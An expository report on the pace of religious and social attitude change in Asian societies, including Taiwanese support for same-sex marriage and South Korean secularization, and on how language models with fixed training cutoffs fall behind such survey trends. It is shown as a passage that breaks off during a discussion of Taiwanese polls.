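# Changing values and frozen training data: attitude change in Asian societies and the AI models that lag behind it

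## Changing opinions and fixed training data

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous amount of writing and uses them to produce text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The writing a model learns from stops at a certain date, but the opinions of the people who use it keep changing. This matters more when opinions change quickly, as they have on some questions in Asian societies, where the change has been very fast.

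The Gender Equality Committee of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, runs a yearly telephone survey on gender and family life. In 2018, 37.4 percent of respondents supported same-sex marriage. The legislature legalized it in May 2019. Support rose to 52.5 percent in 2020 and 60.4 percent in 2021 (Taipei Times, 2021), and reached 69.9 percent in 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025). The average increase was 7.7 percentage points per year from 2018 to 2021 and 2.4 points per year from 2021 to 2025. Such yearly rates can be compared across questions and countries.

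If a developer stopped collecting text at the end of 2020, the model's training text could include news reports of the 37.4 and 52.5 percent figures, along with years of argument from before the law, but not the 60.4 percent figure or anything later. Someone in Taipei who asked the model in 2025 where the public stood might well get the answer "about half", which is 17 points too low. The model might also do better by extending the trend, or worse by relying on the large amount of older text.

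The size of the error also depends on the poll. A survey by the Taiwan Equality Campaign, an LGBTQ+ rights group, put the figure at 54.3 percent in 2025, down 2.2 points from the year before, according to OCAC News. By that measure, "about half" is nearly right. The decline may also be noise, since the group's April 2026 poll, *A Recovery in Support?* (2026), surveyed 1,077 people and had a margin of error of almost three points. Measuring change within one poll series is safer than combining two.

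### What a model learns, and when it stops

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes a very large body of web pages, books and other documents, predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the billions of numbers, known as weights, that produced it. The model learns associations about Pakistanis or Koreans from what people happened to write, not from a table of what Pakistanis or Koreans think.

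*Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) examined the values that three early multilingual models had learned in pre-training. It turned survey questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences in 13 languages, including Indonesian, Urdu, Bengali, Vietnamese and Korean. The values in the models' answers differed between languages but matched the actual survey results only weakly. Those models were tiny by today's standards, but the amount of text available still differs hugely between languages, which is one likely cause of the mismatch. In 2022 the German Wikipedia had about 2.7 million articles, the Bengali one 120,000 and the Tagalog one 43,000. People who write online are also a poor sample of any population.

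Post-training, the later stage, turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference optimization, where it learns from pairs of answers in which a judge has marked one as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how the stance of small Llama and Qwen models changed during post-training, using 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. When they fine-tuned one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, raised the probability of a neutral answer by one point and that of an answer favorable to immigration by 15.

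Preference optimization generally changed models' values less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values, though one method added 27 points to support for action on climate change. The mix of examples can also have a disproportionate effect. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to American opinion questions, varying the share that came from each of two groups. The models' own answers leaned further toward the larger group than the examples did. Both teams worked with small open models, so the exact numbers may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. Still, the results suggest that what a model can report about opinion in Taiwan comes mostly from pre-training, while the stance it takes on a contested question depends heavily on post-training.

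A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developer collected no more training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes an extreme example, a model trained on more than 50 billion tokens of text intended to date from no later than 1913. Commercial developers choose cutoffs much closer to release, usually some months before it.

A model's training cutoff is less exact than a single date suggests. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), Anthropic gave August 2023 as the cutoff of Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, but the model gave 2021 when asked. Later information can also enter during post-training, because the example answers often come from people or newer models that know what happened next. To prevent this, *DatedGPT* (2026), which assembled separate training sets for each year from 2013 to 2024, created its own examples from each year's documents. Text about any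 given month also keeps accumulating for years, so the period just before a cutoff is thinly covered. A poll from that period may appear in a handful of news reports, while thousands of documents describe the older state of opinion.

After training, the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. Conversations with users do not change the weights, so a person who asks about Taiwan in the month of release and one who asks two years later get answers based on the same picture of Taiwanese opinion. The year the model treats as the present is also fixed. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) infers that year from the verb tense a model uses after phrases such as "In 2023 there" and finds that it matches the pre-training cutoff. The picture of opinion and the present year change only when the developer trains a new model or trains the old one further.

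Web search partly solves this problem. Many assistants can look up pages while they answer, and *Static Models, Dynamic World* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists such retrieval among the remedies for stale knowledge. An assistant that searches for Taiwanese views on same-sex marriage can find and quote the 2025 figure. However, searching does not change the model's weights. When a user asks for help with a wedding speech, or for advice about parents who object to a partner, the assistant has little reason to search and relies on what it learned in training.

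### How surveys measure change

Most of the evidence on changing values comes from repeated cross-sections, in which pollsters put the same question to a fresh sample of the population each time. The Taiwanese government's survey works this way, as do the main international programs, which call each round a wave. A repeated cross-section shows the net change in a whole society, and new samples include people who have recently come of age, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds. Taiwan's gain of 23 points between 2018 and 2021 could mean that 23 in every hundred adults came to support same-sex marriage, or that 40 did while 17 stopped supporting it. Over longer periods, cohort replacement also changes the results, as older generations die and younger ones take their place.

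In a panel study, researchers question the same people again at intervals. They can then count the 40 and the 17 directly, and can check what happened to each person in between, such as a marriage or a move to the city. Panels cost more, and people drop out of them, often the young and mobile whose views may be shifting most. Without new recruits, the sample also becomes older than the country's population. Some teams combine the designs. The Dutch branch of the World Values Survey added a panel element to compare the same individuals in 2012, 2020 and 2026, according to PolComm's *World Value Survey* page. Before-and-after answers from the same person are much better evidence of whether chatbots change minds than two separate national averages.

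Four programs supply most of the comparable data on Asia.

| Program | Since | Rhythm | Asian coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 1981 | A wave about every five years | Japan and South Korea from the first wave; by Wave 7 also China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Vietnam and others |
| International Social Survey Programme | 1985 | One topic a year, each returning after roughly a decade | Japan, the Philippines, South Korea and Taiwan, among others |
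| Asian Barometer | 2001 | A wave every few years, mainly on politics | East and Southeast Asia, including mainland China and Vietnam |
| Pew Research Center | 2002 (international surveys) | No fixed waves | Large religion surveys in India (2019–20), South and Southeast Asia (2022) and East Asia (2023) |

The World Values Survey matters most here because nearly all tests of language models use it. National teams give the same core questionnaire, in translation, to a representative sample. Wave 7 ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. Its final update, in April 2024, added interviews conducted in India in 2023, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* page.

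Wave 8 began in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand (World Values Survey, 2025) and has been released only in part. A provisional file from April 2026 holds 40,960 respondents in 24 national samples, eight of them Asian: Bangladesh, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand. China, India, the Philippines, South Korea and Vietnam are missing. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) uses the file to study attitudes toward AI, but other researchers must request it from the survey's archive.

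The surveys used to test models are themselves getting old. In Taiwan, interviews for Wave 7 of the World Values Survey took place in 2019, the year same-sex marriage became legal, so a model could match the latest survey perfectly and still miss most of the change since then. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) reports that models' pictures of countries are on average 4.5 to 7 years behind the most recent survey, but it measures that lag from Wave 7 rather than from the present.

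The other programs are no faster. The International Social Survey Programme last asked its full set of religion questions in 2018, and the final data from its 2027 survey are due in August 2029, according to GESIS's *International Social Survey Programme* page. Pew is strongest on religion, where it combines its own polls with population estimates. In 2026 it published *Buddhism's Recent Decline in East Asia* (Coleman, 2026), on Japan and South Korea, and *The Future of Religion in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Diamant, 2026), which projects that Muslims will outnumber religiously unaffiliated people there by 2040. Such projections count adherents and give little information about how strongly people believe.

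Comparing countries requires more care than comparing one country over time, because translations and answering habits differ. Flanders and Nungsari found that the share of a country's people counted as having a view on AI can shift by as much as 32.4 percentage points depending on how researchers treat "don't know" answers.

### Describing, agreeing and influencing

A model can relate to a population's values in three ways, which are often confused. The first is to describe them. For example, when asked what share of people in Taiwan support same-sex marriage, a model gives a number that can be checked against survey results.

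A model can also answer in line with a population's values. Asked whether two men should be able to marry, or how to respond to a disapproving father, it may give the answer that most people in Taipei would give, or most people in California, or an answer typical of no particular population. These questions have no correct answer, so the model's answers can only be judged by how closely they resemble those of one public or another. A model can have a fair description of Thailand or Pakistan and still not use it until a prompt names the country. Daryani and colleagues put ten World Values Survey questions to four models and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which locates countries on two scales, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the answers lay 0.49 to 0.62 units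 from a country's real position. Naming the country reduced that distance by 0.32 to 0.38 units.

Finally, a model can influence values by changing what the people who talk with it think. Measuring its accuracy or agreement doesn't show whether it has this effect. A model with an outdated picture of Taiwan might pull its users back toward the opinions of 2018, push them past the current average if post-training gave it more liberal stances, or leave their views unchanged. Finding out which of these happens requires an experiment or a panel study.

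Three questions remain, each with its own kind of evidence: how fast religious and social attitudes in Asia change, how far models lag behind them, and whether models themselves change opinion. The first two have to be read together, because the error a lag causes depends on how fast opinion changes. A model that is five years behind is off by one point on a question where opinion shifts by 0.2 points per year, and by twelve points where it shifts as fast as it has in Taiwan since 2021.

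## How fast religion is changing in repeated surveys

Religion is changing at very different speeds across Asia. In South Korea, the share of people with a religion has fallen by about nine percentage points in each of the past two decades. In India and Indonesia, nearly everyone keeps the religion they grew up in, and surveys show little change. The Korean figure is somewhat uncertain, because pollsters who ask Koreans nearly the same question at about the same time get results up to 14 points apart.

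### South Korea

South Korea's census provides the longest official series on religion, with a question asked every ten years since 1985. The share of people with a religion rose from 42.6 percent in 1985 to 50.7 percent in 1995 and 53.1 percent in 2005, then fell to 43.9 percent in 2015 and 34.8 percent in 2025 (Kim 2026, *Two in Three Koreans Have 'No Religion'*). It rose by 0.8 points a year in the first decade and 0.2 in the second, then fell by 0.9 points a year over the next two. The government released the 2025 religion results only in late November 2026, so any model trained before then had 43.9 percent as its latest census figure, nine points above the 2025 share.

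Buddhism accounts for more than half of the loss. Its adherents fell from 7.6 million in 2015 to 5.2 million in 2025, or from 15.5 to 10.5 percent of the population, a drop of half a point per year. Protestants lost about 0.3 points per year and Catholics 0.1. The share of people with a religion fell by more than ten points in every age group but by only 9.1 points overall, because South Korea aged quickly over the decade and older Koreans are more religious. Part of the decline within age groups comes from cohort replacement, which a later section covers.

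A change of method makes the first half of the decline harder to interpret. The census asked every household about religion in 2005, but in 2015 it asked only a sample of one in five, many of which answered online. Some scholars doubted that so many people had really left Buddhism. The 2025 census again used a 20 percent sample, according to Xinhua's *Over half of S. Koreans in their 30s remain unmarried, census shows* (2026). If the new method had caused most of the 2015 drop, the drop over the next decade should have been much smaller. It was the same size, so the decline is very likely real, although the change of method may still have had some effect on the 2015 figure.

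Gallup Korea, which interviews adults in person, has a series almost as long. It began in 1984, and *Survey on Religion in Korea, 2004* was its fourth round. The share with a religion rose from 44 percent in the first round to a peak of 54 percent in 2004 and stood at 40 percent in 2025, according to Korea Herald's *3 in 4 young Koreans have no religion*. Ralston (2017), in *Belief Crossing Category*, notes that the 2014 round found Korean society evenly split between people with and without a religion. The share therefore fell by about 0.4 points per year from 2004 to 2014 and by about 0.9 from 2014 to 2025, which is close to the census rate.

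Religious affiliation fell faster among young adults. The share of Koreans in their 20s with a religion dropped from 45 percent in 2004 to 24 percent in 2025, an average of one point per year, according to Korea Herald's *More young Koreans turning away from religion*. The share is lower still among teenagers. Gallup Korea surveyed 1,039 people aged 13 to 18 in 2025 and found that 12 percent were Protestant, 3 percent Catholic and 2 percent Buddhist, according to *Korea's teens drift from religion, Buddhism hit hardest*.

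After falling in earlier surveys, the share of people with a religion in Gallup's figures rose from 37 percent to 40 percent in 2025. (The Korea Herald dates the lower figure to 2022, while The Blue Roof's *Religion and Irreligion* dates it to 2024.) The three-point rise could be noise, but a much larger series also shows no decline since 2020. The Seoul polling firm Hankook Research asks about religion in each of its fortnightly web surveys and pools the answers by year, with 141,000 collected since 2018. Its yearly report on religion, *2025년 종교인식조사* (2025), puts the share of adults with no religion at 48 percent in 2018, and at 51 percent in 2020 and in every year from 2022 to 2025.

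The three sources can be partly reconciled. The census has no reading between 2015 and 2025, so most of its nine-point fall could have come early in the decade, which would fit the flat trends from Hankook and Gallup. Hankook's method may also hide a decline. The firm fills quotas by region, sex and age from a pool of about 970,000 people who have agreed to take surveys, and only 2.9 percent of those it invited to its November 2025 survey completed it. Catholics make up 11 percent of its respondents, against 6 percent in Gallup's poll and 6.7 percent in the census, so the people in the pool differ from the country as a whole. If they also have more settled religious views than other Koreans, Hankook's trend would look flatter than the real one.

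The sources differ even more on the share of Koreans with no religion. Between 2023 and 2025 it was 51 percent in Hankook's web surveys, 52 percent in a telephone survey by the Pew Research Center, 60 percent in Gallup's interviews and 65.2 percent in the census. The census includes children, who are less religious, but leaving out everyone under 20 would lower its figure by only about two points. The rest of the gap comes from differences in sampling, interview method and wording that nobody has fully separated. At 0.9 points per year, the 14-point gap between the Hankook and census figures equals about 15 years of change. A model that gives 51 percent may be repeating a recent Hankook report, while one that gives 56 percent may be repeating the 2015 census, so it is impossible to tell from the number alone how old the model's information is.

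Forecasts have also underestimated the change. *2010년 41% '무교'… 2070년엔 10명 중 6명으로↑* (Lee, 2026), published two days before the census results, reported a Pew projection that the share of Koreans with no religion would rise from 41 percent in 2010 to about six in ten by 2070. By the census measure, the country had already passed that level, 45 years early. Pew used a different baseline, which explains some of the gap, but a model that learned the projection would still badly underestimate the pace.

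### Slower and steadier societies

Japan has two even longer series, and neither shows much change. The Institute of Statistical Mathematics has run its Japanese National Character Survey every five years since 1953. About 35 percent of respondents said they had a personal religious faith in 1958 and 28 percent in 2013, an average loss of 0.1 points per year. But the figure dropped to 25 percent in 1973 and recovered to 34 percent by 1978, so anyone with only those two waves would have reported a religious revival of almost two points per year.

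Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, has surveyed people aged 16 and over every five years since 1973. It asks which things they believe in, not which religion they belong to, and the list includes gods, Buddhas, the afterlife and the power of charms. About 42 percent chose Buddhas in 1973 and 38 percent in 2018, while the share who believed in nothing on the list rose from 30 to 32 percent. Counts of adherents can make the change look larger. Buddhism was the only major religion whose worldwide numbers shrank between 2010 and 2020, according to Coleman, with Japan and South Korea prominent in the decline. But Japan's population is shrinking, so its number of Buddhists would fall even if the share of people calling themselves Buddhist stayed the same.

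Religion is changing faster in Singapore, and the change may be speeding up. The share of residents aged 15 and over with no religion rose from 17.0 percent in the 2010 census to 20.0 percent in 2020 and 23.9 percent in the 2025 household survey, according to *Religion*, a summary by the national statistics office, SingStat. The increase averaged 0.3 points per year in the first period and 0.8 in the second. Between 2020 and 2025, the Christian share fell by 1.8 points and the Taoist share by 1.5, while the Buddhist share barely changed and the Hindu share grew slightly. The share with no religion also rose among residents aged 55 and over, from 15.2 to 19.4 percent.

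Outside organizations are not allowed to run surveys in mainland China, so the evidence comes from Chinese institutions. The main source is the Chinese General Social Survey, which Renmin University has led since 2003. In 2018 about one adult in ten identified with a religion. Christians were about 2 percent in both 2010 and 2018, although journalists often described a Christian boom in those years. The boom may have ended, but the survey cannot rule out that believers had become more careful about telling an interviewer, since official pressure on unregistered churches increased over the same period.

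Academia Sinica started the long-running Taiwan Social Change Survey in the mid-1980s. It is hard to tell from the survey's figures how fast religion is changing, because people who worship at the same temple may call themselves Buddhist, Daoist, followers of folk religion or nothing at all. People can switch between these labels without changing their religious practice.

In South and Southeast Asia, religious identity is much more stable. India's census recorded 84.1 percent Hindus in 1951 and 79.8 percent in 2011, while the Muslim share rose from 9.8 to 14.2 percent. Both changes average less than 0.1 points per year, and differences in birth rates explain most of them. India has no newer census figures on religion because the government postponed the 2021 census, so even a model trained on current data would lack them. In Indonesia, nearly every adult already calls religion very important,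 so the usual survey question cannot show rising devotion. Growing piety there has been visible in changes such as the spread of the headscarf since the 1980s, which questions about religious membership don't measure.

People can practice their religion less and still identify with it. Social Weather Stations, a Philippine polling institute, found that 64 percent of the country's Catholics went to church weekly in 1991 and 37 percent in 2013. This decline of 1.2 percentage points per year is the fastest in the table below, yet about four in five people in the country still identify as Catholic.

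| Society | Series and measure | Years | Share (%) | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Census, has a religion | 1985–2005 | 42.6 → 53.1 | +0.5 |
| South Korea | Census, has a religion | 2005–2015 | 53.1 → 43.9 | −0.9 |
| South Korea | Census, has a religion | 2015–2025 | 43.9 → 34.8 | −0.9 |
| South Korea | Gallup Korea, has a religion | 1984–2004 | 44 → 54 | +0.5 |
| South Korea | Gallup Korea, has a religion | 2004–2025 | 54 → 40 | −0.7 |
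| South Korea | Hankook Research, has a religion | 2018–2025 | 52 → 49 | −0.4 |
| South Korea | Hankook Research, believes in one or more gods | 2022–2025 | 47 → 48 | +0.3 |
| Singapore | Census, has a religion | 2010–2020 | 83.0 → 80.0 | −0.3 |
| Singapore | Census and household survey, has a religion | 2020–2025 | 80.0 → 76.1 | −0.8 |
| Japan | National Character Survey, has a personal faith | 1958–2013 | 35 → 28 | −0.1 |
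| Japan | NHK, believes in Buddhas | 1973–2018 | 42 → 38 | −0.1 |
| China | General Social Survey, Christian | 2010–2018 | 2 → 2 | 0.0 |
| India | Census, Hindu | 1951–2011 | 84.1 → 79.8 | −0.1 |
| Philippines | Social Weather Stations, Catholics who attend weekly | 1991–2013 | 64 → 37 | −1.2 |

Rows that use the same measure can be compared fairly safely. Comparisons across measures are less safe because a one-point change in belief is not equivalent to a one-point change in membership. Long intervals smooth out jumps like Japan's in the 1970s, while the change over a three-year interval, such as Hankook's on belief, is mostly sampling error.

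### What one interview can say about a lifetime

The most quoted figures on religious change in East Asia come from a single survey, Pew Research Center's *Religion and Spirituality in East Asian Societies*. Between June and September 2023, Pew asked 10,390 adults about their current religion and the one they grew up in, by telephone in Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan and face to face in Vietnam. The two answers differed for 53 percent of adults in both Hong Kong and South Korea, 42 percent in Taiwan, 32 percent in Japan and 17 percent in Vietnam.

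These are very high rates by world standards. In the United States 28 percent had changed, and the rate was 36 percent or lower in all 15 Western European countries that Pew surveyed in 2017. Elsewhere in Asia only Singapore, at 35 percent, came close. Pew counts a move between Christianity and Buddhism, or between any religion and none, as a change, but not a move from Catholicism to Protestantism.

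Most of the movement is out of religion. In Hong Kong, 37 percent of adults had grown up with a religion and no longer had one, as had 35 percent in South Korea. These were the two highest shares among 102 places that Pew has surveyed since 2008. However, 12 percent of South Koreans had become Christian after growing up in another religion or none. Religion gained followers overall in Vietnam, where 55 percent had grown up without a religion and 48 percent had none when surveyed.

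In Hong Kong, 30 percent of adults grew up without a religion and 61 percent have none today, but the survey doesn't show when people left. If the average respondent left childhood 30 years ago and people left religion at a steady rate, the 31-point difference works out to about one point per year. But the difference would be the same if most had left in the 1990s and few in the next two decades, or if departures had accelerated sharply since 2015. The survey also misses everyone who has died or emigrated, and many people have left Hong Kong since 2020.

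People also misremember their past religion, and the Korean data give an idea of how much. In November 2025 Hankook asked 2,000 adults about their religion now and a year earlier. 955 said they had had no religion a year earlier and 1,002 said they had none now, which implies that religious affiliation fell by more than two percentage points in twelve months. Yet Hankook's pooled surveys, with more than 20,000 respondents in each year, found no change between 2024 and 2025. The most likely explanation is that some respondents dated an older change to the past year. If people misdate changes that recent, their accounts of a childhood fifty years ago deserve at least as much caution. Many East Asian families also kept up Buddhist or Daoist rites without giving them a name, so what someone "grew up" as is very open to interpretation.

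### Identity, practice and belief

The most basic difficulty is the word "religion". Scholars brought the concept to East Asia only about a century ago, and the terms they chose (*zongjiao* in Chinese, *shūkyō* in Japanese and *jonggyo* in Korean) suggest an organized body with a hierarchy and members, such as a church. Someone who burns incense for a grandfather and visits a shrine at New Year can therefore truthfully say they have no *shūkyō*.

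Pew's results show that survey questions using the word "religion" miss many beliefs and practices. In Japan only 6 percent called religion very important in their lives, but 70 percent had offered food or drink to their ancestors in the past year. In Taiwan 11 percent called religion very important and 87 percent believed in karma. Of the Vietnamese with no religion, 92 percent had made an offering to ancestors in the past year. The count of Buddhists also depends on the definition. Vietnam's 2019 census found that 5 percent of the population was Buddhist and 86 percent had no religion, while Pew found 38 and 48 percent. According to the US State Department, the census counts people as Buddhist only if they have formally registered with the state-recognized Buddhist organization.

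In Japan the wording of the question changes the answer almost as much. When Pew asked people to name their present religion, nearly half chose Buddhism. In the National Character Survey, only about a quarter to a third say they have a personal faith. Many Japanese families have a Buddhist temple that conducts their funerals, so people can reasonably call their religion Buddhism without thinking of themselves as believers.

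Still, people who drop a religious label tend to practice less, though most keep some of the rites. Pew compared East Asians who had always been Buddhist with those who had left Buddhism and those who had never had a religion. In Taiwan, 91 percent of lifelong Buddhists, 61 percent of former Buddhists and 45 percent of people who never had a religion go to temples. In Hong Kong, 84, 65 and 59 percent of these groups, respectively, burn incense for ancestors. A nine-point fall in the Korean census is therefore a much smaller change than nine people in a hundred giving up religion entirely.

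A badly chosen word distorts the measured level of religious affiliation more than the trend. If *jonggyo* has always led Koreans who keep Buddhist customs to answer "none", the error is in every wave and cancels out when one wave is subtracted from another. The trend becomes misleading when the word changes its meaning or the pollster changes the survey. In Japan, *shūkyō* took on darker associations after members of Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and some people who stopped using the word for themselves may not have changed their beliefs. A change of interview method can also distort the trend. Pew's telephone figure and Gallup's in-person figure for South Korea differ by eight points, so a pollster who switched methods might record what looks like years of secularization in a single wave.

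Different measures of religion can move in different directions. Belief in South Korea has hardly changed in the short time that Hankook has asked about it. Hankook Research's *신과 초월적 세계관* (2026), a report on gods and the supernatural, found that 47 percent of adults believed in one or more gods in 2022 and 48 percent in 2025. The share who denied that any god exists fell from 33 to 30 percent, and more people were unsure. Pew's 2023–24 survey also found that 47 percent believed. The share of people who believe in a god is thus about the same as the share who report having a religion in Hankook's polls, and well above the share who report one in the census.

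Changes in religious practice are harder to interpret. In Hankook's surveys, the share of religious Koreans who take part in services every week rose from 27 percent in 2021 to 37 percent in 2025, but much of this is recovery from the pandemic, which kept people away in 2021. The share can also rise without anyone attending more often, if people who never attend stop calling themselves religious. For example, if 15 of 50 religious people attend weekly, the share is 30 percent. If ten who never attend stop calling themselves religious, it rises to 37.5 percent. That can't explain Hankook's increase, since its share of religious people held steady, but anyone who combines attendance figures with the shrinking census totals has to allow for it.

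The Catholic Church's own membership count, by contrast, is close to a record high. It had more than 6 million registered members in South Korea in 2025, although weekly Mass attendance had fallen from about 21 percent in 2015 to 15 percent, according to Zeale, a Catholic news outlet. The census found only 3.3 million Catholics. Baptized people stay on the register after they stop thinking of themselves as Catholic, so the register can grow while the census count falls by 15 percent. The two sources differ less on the number of people attending. Fifteen percent of 6 million is about 900,000, while applying the 34 percent of self-described Catholics who attend weekly in Hankook's survey to the census total gives about 1.1 million. A model asked how many Korean Catholics there are could repeat either total from its training text and be right by one definition.

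### Whether decline follows a fixed order

*The three stages of religious decline around the world*, a 2025 paper by the sociologist Jörg Stolz and colleagues, proposes that societies become less religious in the same order. It uses Pew's surveys of 111 countries and territories to compare adults under 40 with older ones on attending services, how important religion is to them, and belonging to a religion. In the least secular countries, the young differ from the old mainly in how often they attend services. In more secular countries, they also care less about religion, and only in the most secular countries are they much less likely to belong to one. The paper places African countries near the start of this sequence and many European ones near the end.

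Some of the Asian evidence closely fits a pattern in which religious belonging changes last. In the Philippines, church attendance fell steeply while the share of people identifying as Catholic stayed near four in five. In the Korean Catholic Church, Mass attendance fell while the number of registered members grew. If the pattern holds in other countries, a model tested only on how many people belong to each religion could look up to date long after religious life had changed.

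The pattern looks weakest in East Asia, mostly because of what it counts as participation. Weekly services are a Christian and Muslim habit. In Hankook's survey, 63 percent of Korean Protestants attend weekly, compared with 3 percent of Buddhists, but the firm notes that Buddhism relies more on individual practice, so the 3 percent shouldn't be read as a sign of advanced decline. Japan is even harder to fit into the pattern. Few people there claim a faith or consider religion important, which would put the country in the last stage, but most still make offerings to their ancestors. If ancestor rites aren't religion, Japan may never have been religious in the sense the theory needs. If they are, participation has outlasted both religious identity and the importance people give religion, though under the theory it should have declined first.

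Stolz and colleagues also infer change over time from differences between age groups in a single survey, although people may grow more religious as they get older. This method can miss large changes. In South Korea, the share of people with a religion rose by more than ten points between 1985 and 2005, while the country was industrializing and its schools and universities were expanding rapidly. A theory in which religious change starts with decline does not account for this rise. It also does not easily explain Vietnam, where the people Pew interviewed had, on balance, moved toward religion since childhood.

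## How fast views on family, gender and sexuality are changing

Religious affiliation falls by about one percentage point per year in the Asian societies where religion is declining fastest. Views on sexuality and the family often change by two points per year or more, and support for same-sex marriage in Taiwan briefly rose by almost eight points per year. Other views have not changed or have become more traditional, sometimes in the same country. South Koreans have quickly come to accept couples who live together without marrying, but their support for same-sex marriage is slightly lower than in 2021.

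The table lists repeated surveys on these questions. A minus sign means that fewer people gave the answer, which can be a liberal change, such as fewer Japanese people objecting to sex before marriage.

| Society | Series and answer | Years | Share (%) | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Social Change Survey, gay people should have the right to marry | 1991–2012 | 11.5 → 54.1 | +2.0 |
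| Taiwan | Government survey, supports same-sex marriage | 2018–2021 | 37.4 → 60.4 | +7.7 |
| Taiwan | Government survey, supports same-sex marriage | 2021–2025 | 60.4 → 69.9 | +2.4 |
| Taiwan | Taiwan Equality Campaign, supports same-sex marriage | 2020–2024 | 41 → 56.5 | +3.9 |
| South Korea | Hankook Research, supports legal same-sex marriage | 2021–2026 | 36 → 32 | −0.8 |
| South Korea | Pew, society should accept homosexuality | 2002–2019 | 25 → 44 | +1.1 |
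| South Korea | Statistics Korea, couples can live together unmarried | 2012–2024 | 45.9 → 67.4 | +1.8 |
| South Korea | Statistics Korea, couples should not divorce | 2014–2018 | 44.4 → 33.2 | −2.8 |
| Japan | Pew, society should accept homosexuality | 2002–2019 | 54 → 68 | +0.8 |
| Japan | NHK, women should keep working after having children | 1973–2018 | 20 → 60 | +0.9 |
| Japan | NHK, no sex before marriage | 1973–2018 | 58 → 17 | −0.9 |
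| Hong Kong | University surveys, supports same-sex marriage | 2013–2023 | 38 → 60 | +2.2 |
| Singapore | Institute of Policy Studies, same-sex marriage is not wrong | 2013–2018 | 15 → 27 | +2.4 |
| China | Women's status survey, men belong in public life and women at home (men's answers) | 2000–2010 | 53.9 → 61.6 | +0.8 |
| India | Pew, society should accept homosexuality | 2014–2019 | 15 → 37 | +4.4 |
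| India | National Family Health Survey, wife-beating can be justified (women's answers) | 2005–06 to 2019–21 | 54 → 45 | −0.6 |
| Indonesia | Pew, society should accept homosexuality | 2013–2019 | 3 → 9 | +1.0 |
| Philippines | Pew, society should accept homosexuality | 2002–2019 | 64 → 73 | +0.5 |

Attitudes in Japan changed at a modest rate each year, but the change continued for 45 years. Between NHK's first survey and 2018, the share of Japanese who thought a couple should wait for marriage before having sex fell from three in five to one in six, and the share who thought a woman should keep her job after having children tripled. A change of 0.9 points per year is hard to see between two consecutive polls, but over a working life it is enough to turn a minority view into the majority one.

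In South Korea, some views on family and sexuality are changing quickly and others have barely moved. Statistics Korea's social survey shows acceptance of unmarried couples rising by almost two percentage points per year and objections to divorce falling even faster. Hankook Research's six yearly web surveys from 2021 to 2026 found support for same-sex marriage at 36, 34, 31, 34, 31 and 32 percent, while opposition stayed between 50 and 55 percent. Support for letting same-sex couples adopt stayed between 32 and 35 percent. Young women and men differ widely on same-sex marriage. In 2026, 64 percent of women aged 18 to 29 supported legalizing it, compared with 24 percent of men the same age. Each group had fewer than 80 respondents, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is too large for sampling error to explain.

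In India's National Family Health Survey, people aged 15 to 49 are asked whether a husband is justified in hitting his wife for any of seven reasons, such as neglecting the children, arguing with him or refusing sex. Among women, the share who accepted at least one reason fell from 54 percent in 2005–06 to 52 percent in 2015–16 and 45 percent in 2019–21. Most of the drop came between the last two surveys, at about 1.6 points per year. Among men, the share fell from 51 to 42 percent and then rose to 44. The measure can miss change, because a woman who once accepted all seven reasons and now accepts only one still counts as agreeing.

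Some Chinese attitudes to gender became more traditional during the country's fastest economic growth. The All-China Women's Federation and the National Bureau of Statistics survey the position of women every ten years. Between 2000 and 2010, agreement that men belong in public life and women at home rose by 7.7 percentage points among men and 4.4 among women.

Changes as large as Taiwan's are rare. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) compared the oldest and newest answers to 408 questions from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, making 10,360 comparisons in 72 countries. They scored each change from 0 to 1, based on how many people would have to move how far along the answer scale to turn the old result into the new one. On a question with four possible answers, a score of 0.03 is equivalent to about nine people in a hundred moving by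 one answer. A quarter of the comparisons showed no more change than that, about half fell between 0.03 and 0.10, and only 4 percent reached 0.20. One of the extreme cases is a political question in Bangladesh, where 70.1 percent of people called army rule "very bad" in 1996 and only 38.9 percent did in 2018, a score of about 0.25.

### Taiwan before and after the 2019 law

Taiwan was the first place in Asia to legalize same-sex marriage and has several yearly polls on it, so it offers the best available evidence on whether a law changes opinion. Lin Pei-ting (2020), in *誰支持婚姻平權？* ("Who supports marriage equality?"), compares four surveys from before the law that asked almost the same question. In 1991, 11.5 percent of people agreed that gay people should have the right to marry, 58.5 percent disagreed and 30 percent took no position. Support reached 54.1 percent in 2012 and 57.0 percent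 in 2015, but fell to 46.5 percent in April 2017, with 47.8 percent opposed.

The 2017 figure came from a telephone survey and the earlier ones from face-to-face interviews, which may explain some of the drop but probably not most of it. *關鍵的十年，關鍵的 1/4*, a report by the partnership-rights campaign group TAPCPR, found 53 percent support by telephone in mid-2013, almost the same as the face-to-face result from the year before. In November 2016, a Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation poll reported by Focus Taiwan found 46.3 percent in favor and 45.4 percent against.

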